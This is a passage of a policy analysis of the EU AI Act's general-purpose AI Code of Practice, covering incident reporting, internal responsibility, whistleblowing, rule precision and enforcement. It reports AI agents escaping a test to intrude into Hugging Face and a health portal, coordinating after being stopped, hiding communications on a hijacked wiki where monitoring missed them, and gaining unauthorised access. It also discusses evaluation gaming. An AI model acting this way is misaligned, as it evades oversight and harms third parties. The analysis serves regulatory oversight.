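On this reading, both intrusions fall under the Code's five-day deadline, but neither clearly meets the Act's definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

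### Does the duty cover tests inside a company?

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes instead that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty. He notes that the test was internal and that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. He adds that Article 55(1)(c) applies only to providers of models already on the market.

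Küsters describes the model as unreleased, but more than one model took part in the intrusion. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. The exclusion covers only what happens before release, so it does not apply to a test of Sol. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, but the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes. Sol's part in the intrusion therefore probably triggers the reporting duty, if the harm was serious enough.

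If only the unreleased model had taken part, Küsters would probably be right about the Act. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, which do not include an escape. The Code goes further. Its signatories commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. OpenAI signed the whole Code, so it committed to reporting such incidents even where the Act might not require it.

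This gap will matter more as models become more capable, since companies run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. He suggests that the Commission clarify the reporting of incidents that occur before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be quickest, but only an amendment to the Act could remove the exclusion.

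### Does harm outside the EU count?

Article 3(49) does not limit where the harm occurs, so it also covers a death in Australia. Only the part about fundamental rights refers to EU law, so that part will rarely apply to victims outside the EU.

The Medicare portal's location is a weaker reason for not reporting the breach than the breach's minor effects. A provider could argue that the Act protects the EU market and that Article 55(1)(b) concerns systemic risks at EU level. But Article 55(1)(c), on incidents, contains no such limit, and the Code has providers report who the victims were without excluding anyone. The purpose of reporting also favours including incidents outside the EU. An agent that can enter a health portal in Australia could probably enter a similar one in Austria, and the AI Office would want to know before that happened.

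### When the clock starts

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI first connected its models with the intrusion on 16 July, its report was also due on 21 July, or earlier if it had made the connection sooner.

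OpenAI had a warning before the intrusion. Küsters, summarising a conference talk by two of its employees, writes that the company had found its models coordinating with one another and stopped them. The coordination resumed within two days and eventually led to the break-in. The discovery was at most a near miss, so the Code set no deadline for reporting it, although a report could have done the most good at that point.

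For the Medicare portal, the deadline depends on when OpenAI learned what its agent had done. If it knew in June, the five days ended in June or early July. If it found out only in a later review, the five days started then.

The rule gives more time to a company that monitors its models badly. In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this and that none of the monitoring had caught it. A better rule would start the clock when a company with adequate monitoring would have known. That date is harder to prove, but the AI Office could ask for the company's logs.

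### What OpenAI reported

Herbosch and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* both report that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, but neither gives the date. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that the notification was not early, but it does not show that OpenAI missed the deadline.

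Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence because he spoke on the record for the institution that receives the reports. However, he would not say when the report arrived, and the agents had taken over the site in the spring.

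Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers alleged that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Neither Euractiv nor The Next Web mentions a report to the AI Office about the Medicare portal.

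Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's wording allows this, since nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki or RubyGems. The Next Web notes that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. Without such reports, the AI Office relies on outside researchers to learn of events that may be the best early evidence of loss of control. A short monthly list of near misses would fill this gap without treating each one as an emergency.

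### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in October, after its first general requests to developers, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their models. The attacks happened before the Commission could enforce the Act. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient.

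In November the Commission's questions became more specific. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists four subjects:

- how many incidents happened;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The companies' Model Reports should already contain much of this. One of Measure 7.5's examples of what to report is a chain of thought that humans find less legible. The Commission may have asked because the reports were incomplete or out of date, or because it wanted to check them against fresh answers.

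On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had already disagreed in October about whether the Act covers such research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

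The Commission has a better argument on risk assessment than on incident reporting. Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks from a model's development, and it applies even if no one has suffered serious harm. The companies can answer that this duty also belongs to providers of models on the market and that Article 2(8) still protects research on unreleased ones, but that answer is weak for models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

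### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 describes one way to assign them. A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but other arrangements are possible.

| Responsibility | Task | Who has it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
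| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, including through risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
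| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The sample arrangement makes the head of research responsible for research risks because that person can stop a dangerous experiment. A chief risk officer who has no product to sell can then challenge that person's decision. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single board member.

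This arrangement is weakest in handling incidents. If a model escapes during a test, the executive whose team ran the test also manages the response, and may be reluctant to call the escape serious. A careful company would let the chief risk officer decide whether to report the escape. The Code permits this but does not require it.

Measure 8.2 requires the board to check whether those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that waits weeks for computing time may not finish its tests before a release, even if its responsibilities are clear.

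The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The study analyses the measures' wording, context and purpose, and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for implementing each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

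The study does not bind signatories, but the AI Office can now compare their arrangements with it. The study also applies two general principles of EU law. Under proportionality, a company with 60 employees should not need the same committees as Google. Under *effet utile*, however, a rule should be read in a way that gives it practical effect. A company that appointed a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to test results would match the model arrangement on paper but defeat its purpose.

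### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about an incident before the regulator does. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its indicators. Two of them are that the company informs its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year, and that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations. Because these are only indicators, a company that dismissed a whistleblower could still argue that its risk culture was healthy.

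The binding protection comes from Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's general law on whistleblowers. Article 87 of the AI Act has applied it to reports of infringements of the Act since August 2026. The directive prohibits retaliation, and in court the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for a dismissal. The directive protects people who go to the press only in certain cases, for example if the authorities did not act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

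| | Directive | Code, Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | An infringement of EU law | A systemic risk, even if nobody has broken the law |
| Who has protection | People covered by a member state's whistleblower law | Anyone who worked for the signatory, wherever they are |
| Going to the press | In certain cases | Unclear |
| Legal force | Binding | An example of good practice |

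The Code's wider coverage could matter a great deal, because most of the staff who build these models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco who sends the AI Office a warning may have no claim under any member state's law. The Code is ambiguous about whether it covers going to the press, because it mentions people "publishing or providing information" but then adds "to competent authorities". An engineer who is unsure would be safer using the AI Office's confidential reporting tool.

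## How precise the wording is and whether adherence can be checked

The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the AI Office can check compliance by comparing two dates. It also requires them to promote a healthy risk culture, which is harder to check because inspectors could examine the same company at length and still disagree about whether it has one.

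A deadline is a fixed rule because it specifies exactly what a company must do. The duty to promote a healthy culture is an open standard. Open standards use words such as "appropriate", "adequate" or "state-of-the-art", so somebody has to decide later what they required in a particular case. The Code's required outcomes specify a result and let the company choose the method. For example, a signatory must protect its model's weights against a group comparable to ten professional hackers with a budget of up to €1 million.

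### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The European Commission's text of the Safety and Security chapter defines the main open terms in a glossary.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time |
| State of the art | The most advanced research, technology and governance in the field, ahead of what counts as best practice |
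| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |

Recital (a) of the chapter narrows "appropriate", which looks like the loosest of the three terms. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Recital (f) allows more efficient alternatives if a company can show that they are at least as safe.

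The definition of the state of the art doesn't specify when a new method becomes part of it. Suppose most providers block dangerous answers with one kind of filter, and in March a university publishes a filter that lets through half as many. A signatory that releases a model in April could reasonably argue that nobody has reproduced the result yet, but that argument would be much weaker a year later.

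These definitions apply only to the Safety and Security chapter. The Copyright chapter requires "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing outputs but defines neither word. Its recitals add only that proportionate measures should consider the provider's size, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The glossary also defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum a signatory must do. Items that the Code introduces as examples are optional. Measure 6.1 lists insider threats after "including", so every signatory has to plan for them. Protection against retaliation is among the examples in Measure 8.3, so this protection is not strictly compulsory.

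### Where the Code is exact and where it is open

| Chapter and measure | Requirement | Kind | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | Keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's release | Fixed rule | The files |
| Transparency 1.2 | Answer downstream providers within 14 days | Fixed rule with an open exception for "exceptional circumstances" | Dates of requests and replies |
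| Transparency 1.3 | Protect the documentation against unintended alterations | Required outcome | Comparison with earlier copies |
| Copyright 1.3 | Use crawlers that obey robots.txt | Fixed rule | Crawler logs |
| Copyright 1.4 | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs | Open standard | Tests of the model, reasons for the choice |
| Copyright 1.5 | Act on complaints within a reasonable time | Open standard | Complaint log |
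| Safety and Security 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations | Open standard | Methods, compared with current research |
| Safety and Security 4.1 | At least one risk tier that the model has not reached | Fixed rule | Framework and test results |
| Safety and Security 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Required outcome, at a level the signatory sets | Model Report |
| Safety and Security 5.1 | Appropriate safeguards that withstand attack | Open standard | Adversarial tests |
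| Safety and Security 6.1 and 6.2 | Stop the attackers named in the Security Goal | Required outcome | Mock attacks |
| Safety and Security 7.3 | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Fixed rule | Model Report |
| Safety and Security 9.3 | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | Fixed rule | Dates |

In this sample, the fixed rules mostly concern records, deadlines and reports, while the open standards concern testing and safeguards. The Code is therefore least exact about the work that makes a model safe. This difference is partly justified, because a good deadline does not become obsolete when a new model comes out, whereas a fixed test might.

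Some rules look exact but depend on something outside the Code. The Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO) makes this point about the Copyright chapter in *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. The duty to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt depends on future standards or agreements, and the duty to avoid piracy sites depends on the qualifier "commercial scale" and on an official list. A crawler's operator can easily comply with both duties as long as the lists are short.

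Other provisions combine a fixed rule with an outcome. Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a specific defence, such as alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. A signatory can use another defence if it achieves the same objective and the signatory explains how in the Model Report. This is probably the best design in the Code, because companies can follow the list if they want certainty or depart from it if they have a better idea.

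Measure 8.1, on responsibility inside the company, also offers a detailed arrangement that companies can follow, but it works less well. The European Commission's study of Commitment 8 probably found it most in need of clarification because the presumption of compliance itself contains terms that are open to interpretation. It applies only "as appropriate" for the model's risks, and the company's internal assurance must also be "appropriate".

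Measure 10.1 contains the most important check on the open standards. A signatory that relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method has to record why it chose that method and give the AI Office the reasons on request. The Office can then at least compare the explanations of two companies that interpreted the same word differently.

### What changed between the drafts

The drafters had planned to measure adherence much more closely. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had three levels: commitments, measures and key performance indicators (KPIs). The chairs said some KPIs were missing for lack of time. They also considered "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a given capability would need particular safeguards, with KPIs to measure whether those safeguards were in place.

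The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, dropped the key performance indicators (KPIs) and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final Code. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They had also aimed to simplify the text. Some of the earlier KPIs were qualitative and would not have settled many disputes, but good ones could have helped, for example by recording how many working days each external evaluator had with a model.

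The number of commitments fell from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final Code, partly because the drafters merged several commitments rather than removing them.

The third draft required security that met at least "SL3", the third of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and mentioned the two higher levels as later goals. The final Code does not require any RAND level, perhaps because the drafters wanted to avoid tying an EU code to a private organisation's scale. The minimum is almost unchanged, since the Code's description of ten professionals with up to €1 million closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop. The goal beyond that minimum is vaguer than in the draft, because RAND's higher levels are meant to stop state attackers, while the final Code refers only to "other expected threat actors".

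The third draft also covered theft of training code, training data and algorithmic insights, but the detailed defences in the final Code mainly protect the model's weights. A thief who takes the training methods cannot run the model immediately, but could use them to build a similar one.

The final Code's requirement for external assessment is narrower but more detailed than the third draft's. The third draft committed signatories to obtaining independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final Code requires external evaluators only for the model evaluations, so an evaluator may confirm that a model solves 52% of a set of hacking tasks without judging whether the company's safety margin is wide enough. But it defines independence and describes how a company should search for evaluators. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, providers often preferred to assess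 themselves, while civil society groups wanted mandatory outside assessments. The final text is a compromise between these positions.

The provision on retaliation became longer but weaker. In the third draft, signatories separately committed not to retaliate against workers who informed the authorities about systemic risks. The final Code covers more people and lists more forms of retaliation, but it mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Existing EU whistleblower law may explain the change, since the final recitals refer to it. In their statement on the final text, the chairs considered current legal protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it later did.

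### The case for exact rules

Supporters of more precise wording can argue as follows:

1. A company can plan its testing and security only if it knows in advance what the regulator will accept.
2. Under an open standard, one company may spend a month on a test and its competitor a week, and both may call their work appropriate. The more careful company bears a cost that its competitor avoids.
3. Before the AI Office can show that a company fell short of an open standard, it has to establish what the standard required at the time.
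4. The Code exists to fill in the details that the Act leaves open, so it should use fixed rules wherever it can.

Article 55 of the Act requires model evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and Measure 3.2 of the code repeats the term. Appendix 3 adds useful detail, but a dispute over the quality of a test would still depend on an expert's opinion of current research.

When the third draft came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called the Code crucial for "clarifying and codifying" providers' obligations. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle built with them. The comparison supports regulating models as well as products, but engine standards depend on agreed measurements, and researchers have few of these for manipulation or loss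 of control.

### The case for open standards

The argument for openness starts from the speed of the field:

1. Methods for testing and attacking models change within months.
2. The AI Office has to review the Code only every two years.
3. A test written into the Code could therefore be out of date for most of the time it applied.
4. Companies would also know the test in advance and could prepare their models for it.
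5. The Code should therefore describe what a good test achieves and let companies and researchers improve the methods.

The Act's compute threshold supports the third premise. The chairs wrote in July 2025 that 10²⁵ operations may have suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

The fourth premise is also plausible, and cheating can be simple. Suppose the Code set a maximum score on one hacking test, and a model had a 30% chance of scoring below it on any single run. A provider that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score would have an 83% chance of passing (1 − 0.7⁵). A rule against selective reporting would prevent this, but the provider could still train the model to fail the test's tasks. For much the same reason, the third draft's principles warned against proxy measures and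 wording that companies could circumvent.

These premises justify leaving the choice of evaluation methods open, but not every open term in the Code. The time a company needs to answer a copyright complaint has little to do with progress in AI, so Measure 1.5 could replace "within a reasonable time" with a number of days. The same is true of Model Report updates, which signatories should complete within "a reasonable amount of time". The first review could set both deadlines and allow extensions for difficult cases.

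### Overreach and vagueness

Industry critics accuse the Code of going beyond the Act, while civil society groups complain that it leaves too much to companies. Both can be right, because the first complaint is about whether the Act contains a duty and the second is about whether anyone can check compliance with it. The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is open to both objections, since Article 55 does not mention company culture and a signatory can hardly prove that its culture is healthy. The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is easy to check, but it covers some events that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

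*The AI Act's GPAI Code* described the dispute as a false dichotomy. It argued that a code can translate legal duties into technical terms, spread good practice, and let companies volunteer to do more than the law requires. It warned that companies would stop volunteering if regulators enforced these extra promises as strictly as the legal minimum, and proposed separating the promises from the legal requirements.

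The final Code only partly separates the legal minimum from voluntary extras. In the Transparency and Copyright chapters, signatories "will" do some things and are "encouraged" to do others, such as publishing a summary of their copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter has no comparable division. Marking each measure as part of the legal minimum or as a voluntary extra would answer part of the criticism that the Code overreaches. But the AI Office would then have to take a position on what Article 55 requires, and companies could challenge that position in court.

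### What outsiders can tell about adherence

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code's rules on safeguards (Measure 5.1) and security (Commitment 6) with the policies and practices of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It lists a published safety framework for each of the first five, with versions dated from April to September 2025.

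This method can reveal a gap in a policy, but not whether the company follows the policy. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks in the comparison are older than the Code, so a mismatch may mean only that the company had not updated its policy yet. Meta never signed the Code, so a gap in its framework does not breach a commitment under it.

A company's own account, by contrast, is current but selective. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Daws (2026) reported this on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

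Outsiders can judge compliance most easily where the Code sets a fixed rule. For example, Measure 4.1 requires tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's public framework contains none. Compliance on testing time is harder to judge because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example. External evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks too short, but Anthropic could argue that it was enough for those particular tests.

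The scores researchers have published don't directly measure adherence to the Code. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers public disclosure, but most of the Code's reporting is confidential. The AI Accountability Lab's grades cover the training summary, which is outside the Code. The 2026 index of the Code's four specified risks measures how models behave, which doesn't show whether their developers submit reports on time.

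A full rating of signatories would require their complete Frameworks and Model Reports, which only the AI Office receives. The Office could publish a yearly table of compliance with the fixed rules, showing whether each signatory's reports arrived on time and whether external evaluators took part. The table would not reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in safeguards, and customers could use it to compare providers.

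### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which he considers misleading. They showed that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or had systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

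Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
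- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Most of these questions concern outcomes and open standards. The AI Office cannot tell from the Code what "adequate" evaluator access means at a particular company, so it has to ask. Comparing several companies' answers could also help it set a common minimum.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the safety request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. This may be an efficient use of a small staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company received no request because it had cooperated well or because the Commission had not got to it yet. A separate set of questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

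By early December the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, but had not announced formal proceedings against either.

### A small unit with a large task

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs had recommended far more: 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. These figures may not count exactly the same teams.

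The unit's 36 people, each working 220 days a year, have 7,920 person-days. If testing one model for one risk takes 60 person-days, as in the earlier estimate for external evaluators, the unit could carry out roughly 132 tests a year if it did nothing else. If it spent a third of its time on testing and the rest on reading reports, answering complaints and preparing cases, it could carry out roughly 44, about a quarter of the 160 evaluations a year in the earlier estimate.

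Repeating a quarter of the tests could be enough to deter careless reporting if companies cannot predict which ones the Office will choose. The unit also needs people who can recognise a poor test, and they are hard to recruit. The chairs praised the AI Office's existing technical staff and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts well above normal government rates and sends recruiters as far as California. They also worried that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI developments.

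The Office has made some progress since then. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. According to Uuk, the Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum in November with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. 高 explains that any person or company can also use the new complaint tool to report suspected infringements under the Office's exclusive supervision.

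### Is enforcement too slow?

In the summer, Brando Benifei called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) made a similar demand in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary, with every available step, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines.

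The Commission has not been slow by the standards of EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first formal proceedings, against X, about four months after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms. It then took almost two years to fine the company. A regulator that accuses a company without good evidence may also lose in court, which would weaken its later cases.

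But that timetable is too slow for AI models. After two years, the company would probably have replaced the model several times, and the "state of the art" at the time of its release would be out of date. The Commission should therefore use its quicker powers first, such as evaluating a model or requesting specific safeguards, and leave fines for the end of a longer process.

The letter's other, more fundamental complaint is that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. More precise wording would not solve this problem, because a company can report a false test score even under a clear rule. The AI Office will find out only if it repeats the test, inspects the records or hears from an employee.

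### Revising the Code

The first review of the Code is due by mid-2027. The chairs recommended a fixed schedule for reviews, so that companies know when the rules may change. They suggested that reviews include input from independent experts but take less work than the original drafting. They also proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

Emergency updates would be hard to reconcile with a voluntary code. According to the preamble to the third draft, signatories would need to sign any updated version, and a company has not volunteered for a rule it has never seen. The Code could solve this by having signatories agree in advance to temporary updates on a narrow subject, such as a newly discovered way of stealing model weights, while keeping the right to withdraw.

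The Commission can also make the open terms more precise without revising the Code. Under recital (i), signatories recognise that the Safety and Security chapter must be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance. The Office could, for example, publish a list of evaluation methods that it no longer considers state-of-the-art. This would be faster than a revision, and companies would know the regulator's view before they ran their tests. But guidance can change what signatories have to do in practice without their agreement, so the Office should consult them first and give them time to adapt.

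The three chapters can change at different paces. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had suggested separate codes, partly so that each could be updated independently. Companies can already sign the final chapters separately. The Safety and Security chapter will probably need frequent changes, unlike a company's duty to describe its licence or keep a document for ten years.

### Harmonised standards

The first requests, as Mätzler describes them, were still based on the assumption that a provider would sign the Code or comply with its chapters another way, so no harmonised standard had replaced the Code when enforcement began. Standards for high-risk AI systems have also taken longer than planned, which was one reason the Omnibus postponed the rules on those systems.

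*The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued that a regularly updated code might work better than a standard that is hard to keep current. In the meantime, signatories can use international standards where these cover the provisions of the Safety and Security chapter. According to the third draft, updates to the Code were expected to ease a gradual move to harmonised standards.

Precise wording would matter even more in a harmonised standard than in the Code, because complying with a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. If the standard only required "appropriate" testing, a company could claim the presumption for almost any serious effort, and the AI Office would have to prove the testing was inadequate. The standards bodies could start with areas where experts already agree on methods, such as access controls for stored weights and the format of incident reports. Tests for manipulation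 and loss of control should stay in the Code until researchers have reliable ways to measure these risks.
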